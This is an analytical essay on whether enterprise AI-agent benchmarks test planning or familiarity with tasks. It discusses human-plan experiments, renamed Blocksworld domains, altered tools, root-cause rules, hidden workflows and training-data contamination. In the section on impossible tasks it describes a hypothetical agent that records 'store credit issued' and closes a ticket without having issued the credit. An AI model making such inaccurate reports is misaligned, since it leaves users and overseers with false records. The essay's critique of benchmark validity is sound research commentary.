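If the tasks test planning, scores should fall as the plans get longer, and they do. The closed models' average drops from about 35% on four-step tasks to under 20% on 16-step tasks, and the open-weight models lose 19 points over the same range. The τ²-bench paper found a similar decline in 2025 with older models, whose success rate at fixing phone problems fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

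Malay and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that build up rapidly over long sequences, but the size of the drop doesn't fit that explanation very well. If each step succeeded independently with the same probability p, an agent would complete n steps with probability pⁿ. A success rate of 35% at four steps implies a p of about 0.77, which predicts a success rate of only 1.5% at 16 steps. The closed models succeeded more than ten times as often as that. Most of what goes wrong in a 16-step task therefore also seems to go wrong in a four-step one, where there are far fewer steps to put in order.

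Longer tasks also tend to have more checks to fail, because the annotators had to meet targets for the number of tools and the number of checks together. An agent that planned equally well at every length would therefore still score lower on the long tasks.

The differences between domains suggest that rules matter more than length. The policy column in the table below gives the average pass rate on checks of whether agents followed company rules, and the number of samples with such checks.

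| Domain | Average steps | Claude Opus 4.5 | Policy checks passed (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 6.2 | 51.9% | 79.2% (12) |
| Team chat | 9.4 | 50.0% | 81.3% (8) |
| File storage | 8.7 | 49.5% | 66.7% (6) |
| Calendar | 7.0 | 43.2% | 76.1% (19) |
| Customer service | 12.1 | 34.2% | 45.5% (120) |
| HR | 10.5 | 32.1% | 50.4% (94) |
| Hybrid | 7.8 | 30.7% | 61.1% (18) |
| ITSM | 9.0 | 23.8% | 30.0% (70) |

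ITSM and team chat tasks are about equally long, but Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded twice as often at team chat. ITSM has many more rules, and agents broke them more often. Planning, as defined here, includes following the rules, so this doesn't contradict the makers' claim that the benchmarks test planning. It suggests that agents have more trouble working out what a rule requires than keeping track of a long sequence of steps.

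Allowing a model to reason longer can raise its scores substantially. Malay and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with low, medium and high limits on its reasoning. Between the low and high settings, the share of tasks it solved rose from about 1% to 16.3% in customer service, from about 1% to 6.1% in ITSM, from zero to 16.3% in HR, and from 8.6% to 41.0% in file storage. The gains were uneven, as email scores peaked at the medium setting and ITSM scores were no better on high than on medium.

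Malay and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can't make up for gaps in knowledge of a field, which might explain why GPT-OSS-120B's ITSM score plateaued. But in their main results, GPT-5.2's ITSM score rises from 6.7% to 21.7% between its low and high reasoning settings, so the plateau may come from GPT-OSS-120B rather than from the tasks.

The thinking results are some evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' view, because an agent reciting a memorized answer should gain little from extra reasoning. But a model can use that reasoning for many things besides planning, such as rereading a policy or checking that it has copied an ID correctly.

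The exact tool list might reveal the plan. In one HR example, the four tools are for finding the employee, finding the HR service, finding the staff group and creating the case, which is nearly the solution. The makers acknowledge this when discussing another HR failure, calling the presence of a tool for updating the case a planning signal that the agent missed.

Malay and colleagues also tested whether agents rely on being given a short list of tools, by adding five, ten or 15 tools that Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't need. Its success rate rose by 0.07, 2.35 and 0.64 points respectively, which is effectively no change. This suggests that agents weren't relying heavily on the short list. The result is weaker evidence that they can find the right tool in a large catalogue, since even 15 extra tools are far fewer than the 93 in the ITSM domain. It's also unclear how hard the extra tools were to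 rule out. According to the paper, Claude picked the ones that looked most relevant to each task, but the researchers' dataset card describes them as a random sample.

### The human-plan experiment

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that separates making a plan from carrying it out. Malay and colleagues ran the same agents under three conditions in the three domains they considered most challenging. The agent worked alone in the first condition, followed a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second, and followed a reference plan written by a person in the third. Claude's plan took into account the user's intent, the policies and possible side effects. Each cell below gives the success rate with no plan, with Claude's plan and with the human plan, in that order.

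| Agent's model | Customer service | ITSM | HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 7.1% → 19.6% → 42.2% | 12.2% → 18.1% → 29.1% | 8.2% → 17.2% → 34.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.4% → 15.2% → 33.9% | 6.7% → 11.7% → 20.9% | 7.6% → 17.9% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8% → 16.8% → 37.2% | 5.6% → 12.2% → 23.3% | 7.1% → 19.6% → 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% → 27.4% → 55.7% | 17.6% → 22.2% → 33.3% | 21.6% → 30.4% → 56.5% |

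Human plans raised the three weaker models by 14 to 35 points, two to three times as much as Claude's plans did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 39 points in customer service, 16 in ITSM and 35 in HR. With Claude's plan, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did about as well in customer service as Claude did without a plan. Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck and that even small models can carry out a good plan.

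They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan, divide it into subtasks and give each one to a separate subagent. This did worse than the plain planner in all three domains. It scored 18.5% in HR, compared with 21.6% for the agent working alone, and was also slightly below the agent working alone in customer service. The makers say this is because later steps depend on what earlier steps did to the database, and dividing the work breaks those links. That is plausible and fits their view of the tasks as long chains of dependent decisions, but poor communication between the subagents would produce the same scores.

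Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans for itself are in one respect better evidence than the human ones, because they can't contain facts that the agent lacked. Claude writes each plan from the same request, policy and tools it has when it works without one. Following these plans still raised its success rate by 10.7 points in customer service, 4.6 in ITSM and 8.8 in HR. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, but writing the plans also made the model think ahead about rules and side effects, which is planning. So the benchmark is at least partly a test of planning.

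The human plans added another 28, 11 and 26 points. The makers' claim that planning is the dominant bottleneck depends on what those points represent.

### What else a human plan might supply

A worked solution to a physics problem will help a student who lacked a strategy, a formula or a hint about what the examiner wanted, so the improvement doesn't show which was missing. The human plans have the same problem, because they came from the same annotation process as the checks.

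In one of the HR tasks, an administrator says that an employee's account problem has been resolved and asks the agent to "wrap up" his case and add a survey. The case is still awaiting approval, and the administrator doesn't say that anyone has approved it. In the expected solution, the agent switches off two open tasks, closes the case and marks the pending request as approved. This reading is reasonable because administrators are allowed to give approval, but a careful clerk might want to ask first, which the policy forbids the agent to do. One of the checks is whether the request has been marked as approved. A plan that includes "mark the request as approved" helps the agent order the steps, but it also gives the agent the intended reading of an ambiguous instruction.

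The ITSM task in which two incidents share a number raises a similar doubt. Its expected solution needs a second search to find the right incident, but the prompt printed in the paper for another ITSM task requires exactly one lookup per record type. If the same instruction applied here, an agent following it had a reason to stop after the first search, and only the task's author could say that this task was an exception.

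The way the annotators selected tasks could make such cases more common. They tried drafts on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, fixed the faults they found, and discarded the tasks that were too easy. A task is more likely to look hard, and so to be kept, if the models and the author read a rule differently. Reviewers then checked every task for clarity, which should have removed many of these cases. Any that remained would make human plans look especially valuable, because the plan gives the model the reading that passes the check.

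A plan may also reflect knowledge of the field. More than 160 people with degrees in engineering, computer science or related subjects worked on the benchmark through the data company Turing, joined by specialists for technical domains such as ITSM and customer service. Someone who already knows how IT departments close a change request doesn't need to work it out. Malay and colleagues conclude from the gap between human and model plans that models fall well short of human strategic reasoning. But the people in this comparison had set the problems themselves and had reviewers to correct them, so the gap doesn't show how well a competent person new to the tasks would plan them.

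Agents also failed many tasks when they were given a human-written plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed 44% of the customer service tasks, 67% of the ITSM tasks and 44% of the HR tasks, and the weaker models failed between 58% and 79%. Some human plans may have been too general to follow exactly. Even so, carrying out a plan is probably not the easy part, since the best agent failed two-thirds of the ITSM tasks.

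The gap between strong and weak models supports the same conclusion. If models differed mainly in planning, giving them all the same plan should narrow the gap. Without a plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Qwen3-4B by 13 points in customer service and 14.5 in HR. With the human plan, it led by 18.5 and 20. The lead shrank only in ITSM, from 12 points to 10. Qwen3-4B scored so close to zero without a plan that the original gaps may understate the difference between the models, and the ratio between their scores fell in every domain, but skill in execution clearly matters.

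### How to separate strategy from information

A better experiment would divide each human plan into two documents. One would list, in random order, the facts and interpretations of rules that the plan relies on, for example that a retired article may be republished or that the administrator's message counts as approval. The other would give the order of the steps without those facts and interpretations. Researchers would then run the same agent with neither document, with each one alone, and with both. If the first document produced most of the gain, the agents had mainly lacked information, whereas if the second did, they had lacked a strategy.

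Another useful test would be to have experts write new plans, seeing only what the agent sees and not knowing the checks. If these plans worked as well as the originals, inside knowledge could not explain the gain. Outside researchers would probably have to write their own plans anyway, because the fields listed for the public dataset include the checks but no human plans.

The closest existing precedent is in τ²-bench, which gave agents the exact sequence of tool calls that would fix a customer's phone. This raised success rates, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1. Replacing the company's policy with a version that described the workflow for each type of problem in more detail helped only slightly. These results appear to favour the planning explanation, because general knowledge of the procedure helped less than the solution to the particular case. But the original policy often gave step-by-step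 procedures already, so the new version had less to add, and the exact list of tool calls contained the facts of the case as well as the order of the calls.

Other evidence suggests that clearer instructions alone can help as much as a human plan. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) used SOP-Bench, a collection of tasks in which an agent follows a company's written procedure. They rewrote the procedures to specify which tool each step needs, which thresholds apply and what to do in unusual cases. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 61% to 83% across 12 domains. The original procedures already gave the agent steps to follow, so the rewrite mostly added precision. Adding only a description of the tools to the original text made almost no difference.

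Part of that gain is suspect. Schabert and Peters had corrected some procedures after pilot runs on tasks from the same benchmark, and after the rewrite DeepSeek V3.2 gave more correct answers without carrying out the procedure. Counting only answers from runs that used at least half the expected tools reduces the gain from 22 points to 18, which is still within the range of the human-plan gains for the weaker models.

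Schabert and Peters then gave the agent the rewritten procedure one step at a time, so it no longer had to track the order. This helped the smallest of their four models but slightly lowered the raw accuracy of the other three, which could no longer look ahead. So once the instructions were precise, following the sequence was not the main difficulty for the more capable models. EnterpriseOps-Gym requires more than following a sequence, since its agents have to build one from general policies.

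*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026), a study by several of the same ServiceNow researchers, comes closer to that situation. The researchers asked models to predict which database fields would change after a given action, in systems where one change can trigger others. They scored each prediction by dividing the number of changes that were both predicted and actual by the number that were predicted, actual or both. Four leading models scored about 10 out of 100 without the company's business rules and 38 to 42 with them.

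Information therefore made a fourfold difference, which supports the critics of the human-plan experiment. But the models still missed or invented many changes even when given the rules. That supports the benchmark makers, because an agent that can't predict what an action will do will struggle to plan, however much it knows. The database layouts were synthetic, so the models couldn't have remembered them from real companies.

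The benchmark makers' best reply is that interpreting rules is part of planning, because an office worker plans largely by working out what the rules require in the case at hand. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, the agent has the company's policy in its prompt and can retrieve any other data with one query. A human plan therefore contains mostly conclusions that the agent could have drawn for itself, and drawing them is what Malay and colleagues mean by "constraint aware planning".

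The reply is convincing for tasks where the text determines the right action. The agent that ignored three mismatches in an incident record and the one that forgot to mark a case as pending both had all the information they needed. The reply doesn't cover tasks where two readings are defensible but the check accepts only one. In those tasks, the plan gives the agent the author's choice, which it couldn't have worked out by planning. The published results don't show what share of the tasks are like this, so the 14 to 35 points are best read as an upper limit on what the weaker models would gain from planning the way a human expert does.

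### Requests that can't be carried out

Thirty of the tasks are impossible. The agent may lack a necessary tool, the policy may forbid the action, or something the task needs may be unavailable, such as an employee whose account is inactive. Each request combines three or four conditions, so the agent has to consider them together to see that it can't comply. About ten checks per task then test whether the agent left the database in the correct state. GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting scored highest, at 53.9%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 53.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.0%.

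These tasks test whether the agent checks that a goal is reachable before it starts changing things. Suppose the customer's account in ticket 4471 is frozen and can't receive credit. An agent that writes "store credit issued" and closes the ticket before it tries to issue the credit leaves a false record that it can't correct. An agent that checks the account first can report the problem and leave the ticket open. Ordinary tasks mostly miss this difference because both agents would pass them.

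Some of the failures may reflect the instructions as much as the agents' planning. Several of the benchmark's printed prompts, including those for email, calendars and ITSM, state that the agent has full authority and needn't ask for permission. If the impossible tasks use the same wording, it encourages the agent to act. The sample is also only 30 tasks. A score near 50% therefore has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the order of the leading models is very weak evidence of which is best.

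These scores are also hard to read as a measure of planning because the checks inspect the database, so an agent that did nothing would presumably pass all 30 tasks. Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in τ-bench. For example, GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the impossible tasks at its low setting than at its high setting (53.9% compared with 50.0%), but much worse overall (21.9% compared with 31.8%). A fairer test would pair each impossible request with a possible one that differs in a single fact, such as whether the account is frozen, and give credit only if the agent declines the first and completes the second.

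## The case that success reflects familiarity with the task

Malay and colleagues kept their tasks fixed and varied the help that agents received. Sceptics of the planning claim instead give no extra help and change a task's wording or software while keeping the underlying problem the same.

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal, and rules about what each action requires and changes. If someone consistently replaces every name with a new one, any plan that solved the original problem still works after the same replacement, and the shortest plan stays the same length. An agent that works through the rules should therefore succeed about equally often on both versions. If its success rate collapses, the original names must have been helping it, probably because it had seen many problems that used them.

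### Blocksworld in disguise

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built the best-known test of this kind. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes Blocksworld, an old puzzle in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. "Mystery Blocksworld" is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and properties. Here is a small problem in both vocabularies.

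| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blocks a, b and c are on the table with nothing on top of them; the hand is empty | "Planet" and "province" are true of a, b and c; "harmony" is true |
| Goal | a is on b | a craves b |
| First action | Pick up x: needs x on the table and clear, and an empty hand; the hand then holds x | Attack x: needs planet x, province x and harmony; "pain x" is then true |
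| Second action | Stack x on y: needs the hand to hold x, and y to be clear; x is then on y | Overcome x from y: needs pain x and province y; x then craves y |
| Plan | Pick up a, stack a on b | Attack a, overcome a from b |

The right-hand column sounds like nonsense, but the prompt gives all the rules, so the plan still follows from them. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that treats names as arbitrary labels, solved all 600 Mystery problems.

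In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems written in plain English, but only one of 600 with misleading names and none with random names. Other prompts gave slightly higher scores on the renamed problems (26 and 12 of 600 in *PlanBench*), but the conclusion was still that GPT-4's success on the ordinary version probably came from pattern matching. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on Blocksworld plans solved none of the renamed problems and tended to keep using the original actions, even though its prompt contained the new rules.

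OpenAI's o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, narrowed the gap in 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the misleading ones and 37.3% of the random ones. So o1 could solve many of the problems without the familiar words, but its score still fell by almost half on the misleading version and by more than half on the random one.

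### The same test on newer models

These results are now out of date. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The new problems are much harder than PlanBench's, which have at most five blocks; some of the new ones have hundreds. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and checked every plan with a validation program.

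| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a competition-winning planning program on problems with random names. The original PlanBench sets barely distinguish the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four of them, two of which use disguised names.

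A model may still recognize a disguised domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, identifying Sokoban, for example, as the puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It never recognized the other four. With the disguise, the number of problems it solved fell from 141 to 134 in the unrecognized domains and from 104 to 97 in the recognized ones, a net loss of seven in each group. If its success depended on recognition, it should have lost many more in the unrecognized domains, so this is good evidence that the model can plan from unfamiliar rules.

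The small drops that remain are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning on the random names and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some failures may come from the extra reasoning needed to tell meaningless strings apart. Meaningful names are also a legitimate aid, and a person would find the task harder without them too.

Renaming the parts of a problem hurts weaker models more, and the loss grows with the number of new names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 Blocksworld problems and renamed a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the actions and properties. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, solved 27 problems with the ordinary names and 16 with all of them replaced. It never declined to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or that the rules didn't allow at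 that point, so part of the loss may come from clerical errors.

In all these puzzles, though, the prompt contains every rule and the model sees the whole starting state. An office agent has neither advantage, so the good puzzle results from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether it plans or relies on familiar patterns.

### Agents whose tools have new names

Nobody seems to have published a test of ITBench or EnterpriseOps-Gym in which the actions are renamed. The closest equivalent is *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 16 other environments, including a web shop, a database and a simulated household. The researchers replaced the names of the actions with synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in the other. They changed nothing else, so an agent could still work out what each action did by reading its full written description.

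Scores fell most for agents that developers had fine-tuned on recordings of a stronger model doing tasks in the same environments. AgentLM-14B, one such agent, scored 61.2 in the web shop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no publicly known training of this kind, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5 respectively.

In the household tasks, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score with the original names from 46 to 51, but lowered its scores with new names from 47 and 52 to 36.5 and 37.5. A researcher who ran only the standard benchmark would have seen the five-point gain and missed the drop.

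This is the sceptics' best evidence about agents, but it doesn't justify assuming that every high score reflects only familiarity with the task. Many fine-tuned agents in the study kept part of their gain after the renaming. A collapse in score also doesn't always mean that an agent had practised in the environment. GPT-5 mini scored 36.2 in the web shop, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.3 with symbols. Since its score barely fell with synonyms, the collapse probably happened because the symbols themselves were hard to interpret.

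The two versions suggest how to test an enterprise benchmark. EnterpriseOps-Gym's 512 tools could keep their original names in one run, have new but sensible names in a second, and have symbols for names in a third, with the same descriptions throughout. A drop in scores between the first and second runs would point to familiarity with those particular tools. A further drop in the third would show only that sensible names help. The renaming needn't take long. *EO-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse satellite data, changes only the first word of each tool's name, so that "compute_vegetation_mask" becomes "derive_vegetation_mask". In ITBench, researchers could rename the services of Astronomy Shop, whose code is public, and rearrange which ones call which. An agent that had learned the shop's layout in training would then have to work out the new one from the traces.

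### Tools and instructions that change

Other studies alter more than names, which makes them more realistic but harder to interpret. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated software updates on 123 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Over five rounds, a language model edited the servers' code to add, remove or change tools, parameters and descriptions. It was instructed to keep the old functions working. Another model scored agents from 1 to 10 on 201 tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, but Claude Opus 4.6 only from 7.15 to 6.77.

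Replacing a tool the agent knew made almost no difference (+0.10 points), and neither did removing parameters (+0.08). If habit were the main cause, replacing a familiar tool should have lowered scores a lot. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Agents seem to have struggled more with a larger, more complicated set of tools than with the loss of familiar ones.

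In one of the printed failures, the agent did worse because it paid attention to the new text, which is almost the reverse of habit. It had to list morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and found them all. The updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed the rest.

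*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) made the changes closest to office work. It tested ten recent models on two benchmarks, APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which has long tasks across many software applications. The researchers took 25 tasks from each benchmark and made 12 altered versions of each task by removing, adding or falsifying information in the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier context or the description of the tools. A valid route to the goal always remained, though the agent sometimes had to ask for a missing fact.

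On average, the models lost 21.8% of their score on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. Scores on the unaltered tasks did not reliably predict which models would lose the most. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the professional tasks, 88.0, but fell to 47.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. A company choosing between them by the standard score would have picked the model that did much worse when a document was wrong or incomplete.

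These losses show how often agents fail to check the information they are given. They don't measure familiarity, because wrong information can defeat a good planner too. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original, and found that it rarely questioned the altered material. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found a similar gap on simpler tool calls. Seven models averaged 97.9% under clean conditions, but their scores under disturbance ranged from 66.4% to 76.6%.

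In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), most leading models performed almost as well on τ-bench when requests were reworded, and they recovered from tool errors and timeouts. Rewording should have hurt their performance if they had been matching memorized requests word for word. But the study didn't change the database layout or tool versions, the changes most likely to expose learned routines in an office system.

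### What the agent knew about the system

Diagnosing a failure takes a method and knowledge of how faults usually look in that system. A benchmark score combines the two. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried to separate them using OpenRCA, a benchmark in which an agent receives half an hour of metrics, logs and traces from a failing system. Depending on the question, the agent must name the faulty component, the type of fault, the time it began, or some combination. A "full score" means the agent correctly named everything the question asked for.

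Agents normally choose their own evidence as they reason, so a better method also produces different evidence. Gopal and Krishnan avoided this by extracting the unusual measurements in advance and giving every version of the agent the same set and the same tools. They could then vary two things separately: a fixed five-step procedure for working through the evidence, and a document of rules about which signals point to which fault. The main experiments all used GPT-5.2.

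The rules came from the first of two deployments of an online marketplace. For each of its 70 cases, a second agent received the correct answer and reconstructed the chain of evidence that led to it. Another step turned these reconstructions into general rules and discarded any that didn't cite a specific piece of evidence. Gopal and Krishnan then tested the rules on 78 cases from the second deployment.

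| Rules given to the agent | Full score with the procedure | Full score without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.10% (11 cases) | 28.21% (22) |
| Written from fault names and the list of metrics | 19.23% (15) | not tested |
| Hand-written | 24.36% (19) | not tested |
| Mined from the first deployment | 35.90% (28) | 42.31% (33) |

The rise from 14.10% to 35.90% shows that the agent had lacked knowledge it could use. The model, evidence and procedure were the same, and the rules didn't contain the answers to the second deployment's cases. This is the only comparison in the table that remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

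The 19.23% comes from a control in which the same model wrote rules for the same faults but saw only the fault names and the list of available metrics, with no past incidents. This tests whether general knowledge of computer systems is enough, or whether any document of rules would help. The control's rules helped a little but scored 16.67 points below the mined rules, a difference that just misses statistical significance. The control may have done worse because the model's guesses about where faults would show up were reasonable in general but wrong for this system. Of the control's 180 citations, 53 were to metrics that never showed an unusual value in this system, compared with one of 168 for the mined rules.

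Hand-written rules reached 24.36%. People wrote them with an AI coding assistant after inspecting a sample of failures and their answers, so these rules also contain local knowledge. The mined rules solved nine more cases, but that gap could be due to chance or to the number of incidents used to produce each document, so it is weak evidence that mining beats human experts.

Removing the procedure raised the score every time, though none of these differences was statistically significant after correction. Most of the harm seems to come from one sensible-sounding instruction, which tells the agent to prefer whichever anomaly began first. In OpenRCA, the first minutes of a window often still show the effects of the previous fault, and the instruction led the agent to blame those. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted only that instruction, the agent solved 19 cases instead of 11.

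Method may still matter. The procedure suited this system poorly, and 37 of the 158 mined rules concern when a fault began or how to choose between candidates, which is partly method. The second deployment also had the same arrangement of services and the same list of possible faults as the first, and nobody has tried the rules on an unrelated system. Still, an agent that reasons equally well can score 14% or 36% on root cause analysis depending on what it knows about the system, and the usual leaderboard doesn't show which agents had that knowledge.

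### Effects that a newcomer can't foresee

An agent cannot work out some facts about a company's systems from the task. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which change records automatically when certain conditions hold. The agent sees the reply to each of its actions but not what the workflows do afterwards.

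Suppose an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee who already has several. Each item's security level is within the employee's clearance, so the assignments look fine. But one workflow lowers an employee's clearance by one level when they hold more than three items, and a second workflow then removes any equipment whose security level exceeds the new clearance. The agent receives two success messages, but the employee ends up without equipment they're supposed to have.

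Gupta and colleagues ran agents on 50 tasks averaging 13 steps and counted how often the agents reached the goal, and how often they did so without breaking a constraint. They then reran the tasks and, after each action, showed the agents an audit log of every change in the database.

| Model | Goal reached, replies only | Also broke no constraint | Goal reached, with audit log | Also broke no constraint |
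|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Without the log, the best model completed four of the 50 tasks cleanly. Gupta and colleagues call the idea that an agent can perform well in such a system on first contact "largely a fallacy". If they are right, low scores there are poor evidence that agents can't plan, because no newcomer could have predicted the workflows. A very high score would raise the suspicion that the agent already knew the workflows, unless it had investigated the system first.

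An agent could, however, try an action on a harmless record and check what else changed, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. The audit log gives the agent some of this information, but even with it Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed or broke a constraint in 70% of tasks. The log also shows changes only after they happen, so reading it isn't the same as knowing the workflow beforehand. Nair and colleagues gave models the business rules in advance, and the models still mispredicted many of the changes. Missing knowledge explains much of the failure in these systems, but some of it looks like a weakness at following consequences through several steps.

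### Practice in one company

If scores depended only on knowing a particular environment, practice in one company should not help in another. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI tested this with a simulated retailer of computer parts that has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. They trained the open-weight model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer support tasks in a single pass, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher grade.

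On 150 held-out tasks in the same company, the model's pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also rose on benchmarks the model hadn't been trained on, from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-bench and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon. The share of Toolathlon tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

The Toolathlon result is hard to explain if success reflects only familiarity with the task. Toolathlon's tasks include grading coursework and managing Kubernetes deployments, so knowing a parts retailer's database can't have helped. Mehta and colleagues found that the trained model broke tasks into the right steps more often and applied conditions such as time limits more consistently. It also took more turns on Toolathlon, an average of 33.2 compared with 27.9, so some of the gain may come from persistence.

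The results also partly support the sceptics. After one pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 on the held-out Corecraft tasks (36.76% compared with 33.49%). On Toolathlon, it scored between Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller Anthropic model, and Grok-4. GLM 4.6 hadn't seen the answers to the held-out Corecraft tasks, but it still had the advantage of having trained on tasks from the same company. A ranking based on such a test therefore partly reflects how much each model has practised in similar surroundings.

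The study used one model and didn't compare its training with training on simpler or less realistic tasks, so it can't show that realism produced the transfer, as Mehta and colleagues suggest it did. Any practice with tools might have produced the same transfer.

### Runbooks and local knowledge

Defenders of the benchmarks can accept most of this evidence and still reject the conclusion. Human engineers also depend on familiarity. They keep runbooks, which are written instructions for known problems, and they fix a failure sooner if they have seen it before, which nobody considers cheating. Gopal and Krishnan's mined rules are in effect a runbook, and a company would prefer the agent that solves 28 cases to the one that solves 11. On this view, a benchmark that removed every advantage of experience would measure something employers don't want.

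The reply holds when the agent's new workplace resembles the test. A company that runs a standard version of the same software, with similar rules and faults, benefits from what the agent already knows, whether or not that counts as planning. The two marketplace deployments illustrate how close the resemblance may need to be.

Defending the score as a measure of experience fails when people use it to predict an agent's work in a different system. Knowing which service usually breaks in Astronomy Shop doesn't help an agent at a bank whose services have other names and dependencies. Expertise in a simulated company has little value in itself, because the company has no customers. ITBench and EnterpriseOps-Gym also claim to test reasoning and planning, and explaining the score by experience gives up that claim.

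The same problem arises inside one company over time. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes how an agent's working routine can break without warning when a tool's parameters, the written procedure, the underlying model or the harness changes. Such changes are common. Liu and colleagues traced the version histories of 515 tool servers and found that developers had later modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools, so a score that depends on the old version soon goes out of date.

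Human expertise also includes noticing when a routine no longer applies. An experienced engineer who finds that a command has a new name reads the manual and carries on. Some of the fine-tuned agents that Gu and colleagues examined kept calling the old names, even though the prompt gave the new ones with full descriptions. These agents had familiarity without the understanding that makes it useful in a person, and such familiarity fails in unusual incidents for which no runbook exists.

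Knowledge in a prompt is also easier to correct than knowledge acquired in training. When the advice to blame the earliest anomaly turned out to be harmful, Gopal and Krishnan could find the sentence in the prompt and delete it. A habit acquired in training can't be removed this way, and the model's owner may not discover it until the software changes.

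## Whether the answers were available to the agent

An agent doesn't need experience with a type of task or a piece of software if it has the answer. It could get the solution to ticket 4471, for example, in three ways. The model might have been trained on the ticket and its solution. Its developers might have tuned it on a published copy of the ticket until it passed. Or the agent might find the solution during the test, on a website or in a file that its tools can open.

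### Answers in the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test tasks, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. For most models only the developer can do this, and few publish the result. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, cites an October 2024 count in which only nine of 30 prominent language models came with information about overlap between training and test data.

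Outsiders can compare a model's results on tasks published before and after its training data ends. Roig describes a test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. Easy problems didn't become harder at that date, so the model had probably memorized the older ones.

That comparison works because Codeforces keeps adding problems. The makers of an enterprise benchmark usually publish their tasks all at once, so there is no later batch to compare. Researchers could instead compare models trained before the release with models trained after it, but the later models are also more capable.

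### Tuning on public tasks

Published tasks stop being a fresh test once developers fine-tune a model on them. The same is true if developers rewrite the prompts after each failure without changing the model, as Turkkan and colleagues did with ITBench's billing questions.

One way to detect this is to compare scores on the original tasks with scores on close variants. *JudgeAgent* (2025) describes an experiment in which several models were deliberately fine-tuned on a benchmark's own questions. Their scores rose much more on those questions than on new ones that extended them. The models had heavy, direct exposure to the questions, so lighter tuning might leave a gap too small to notice.

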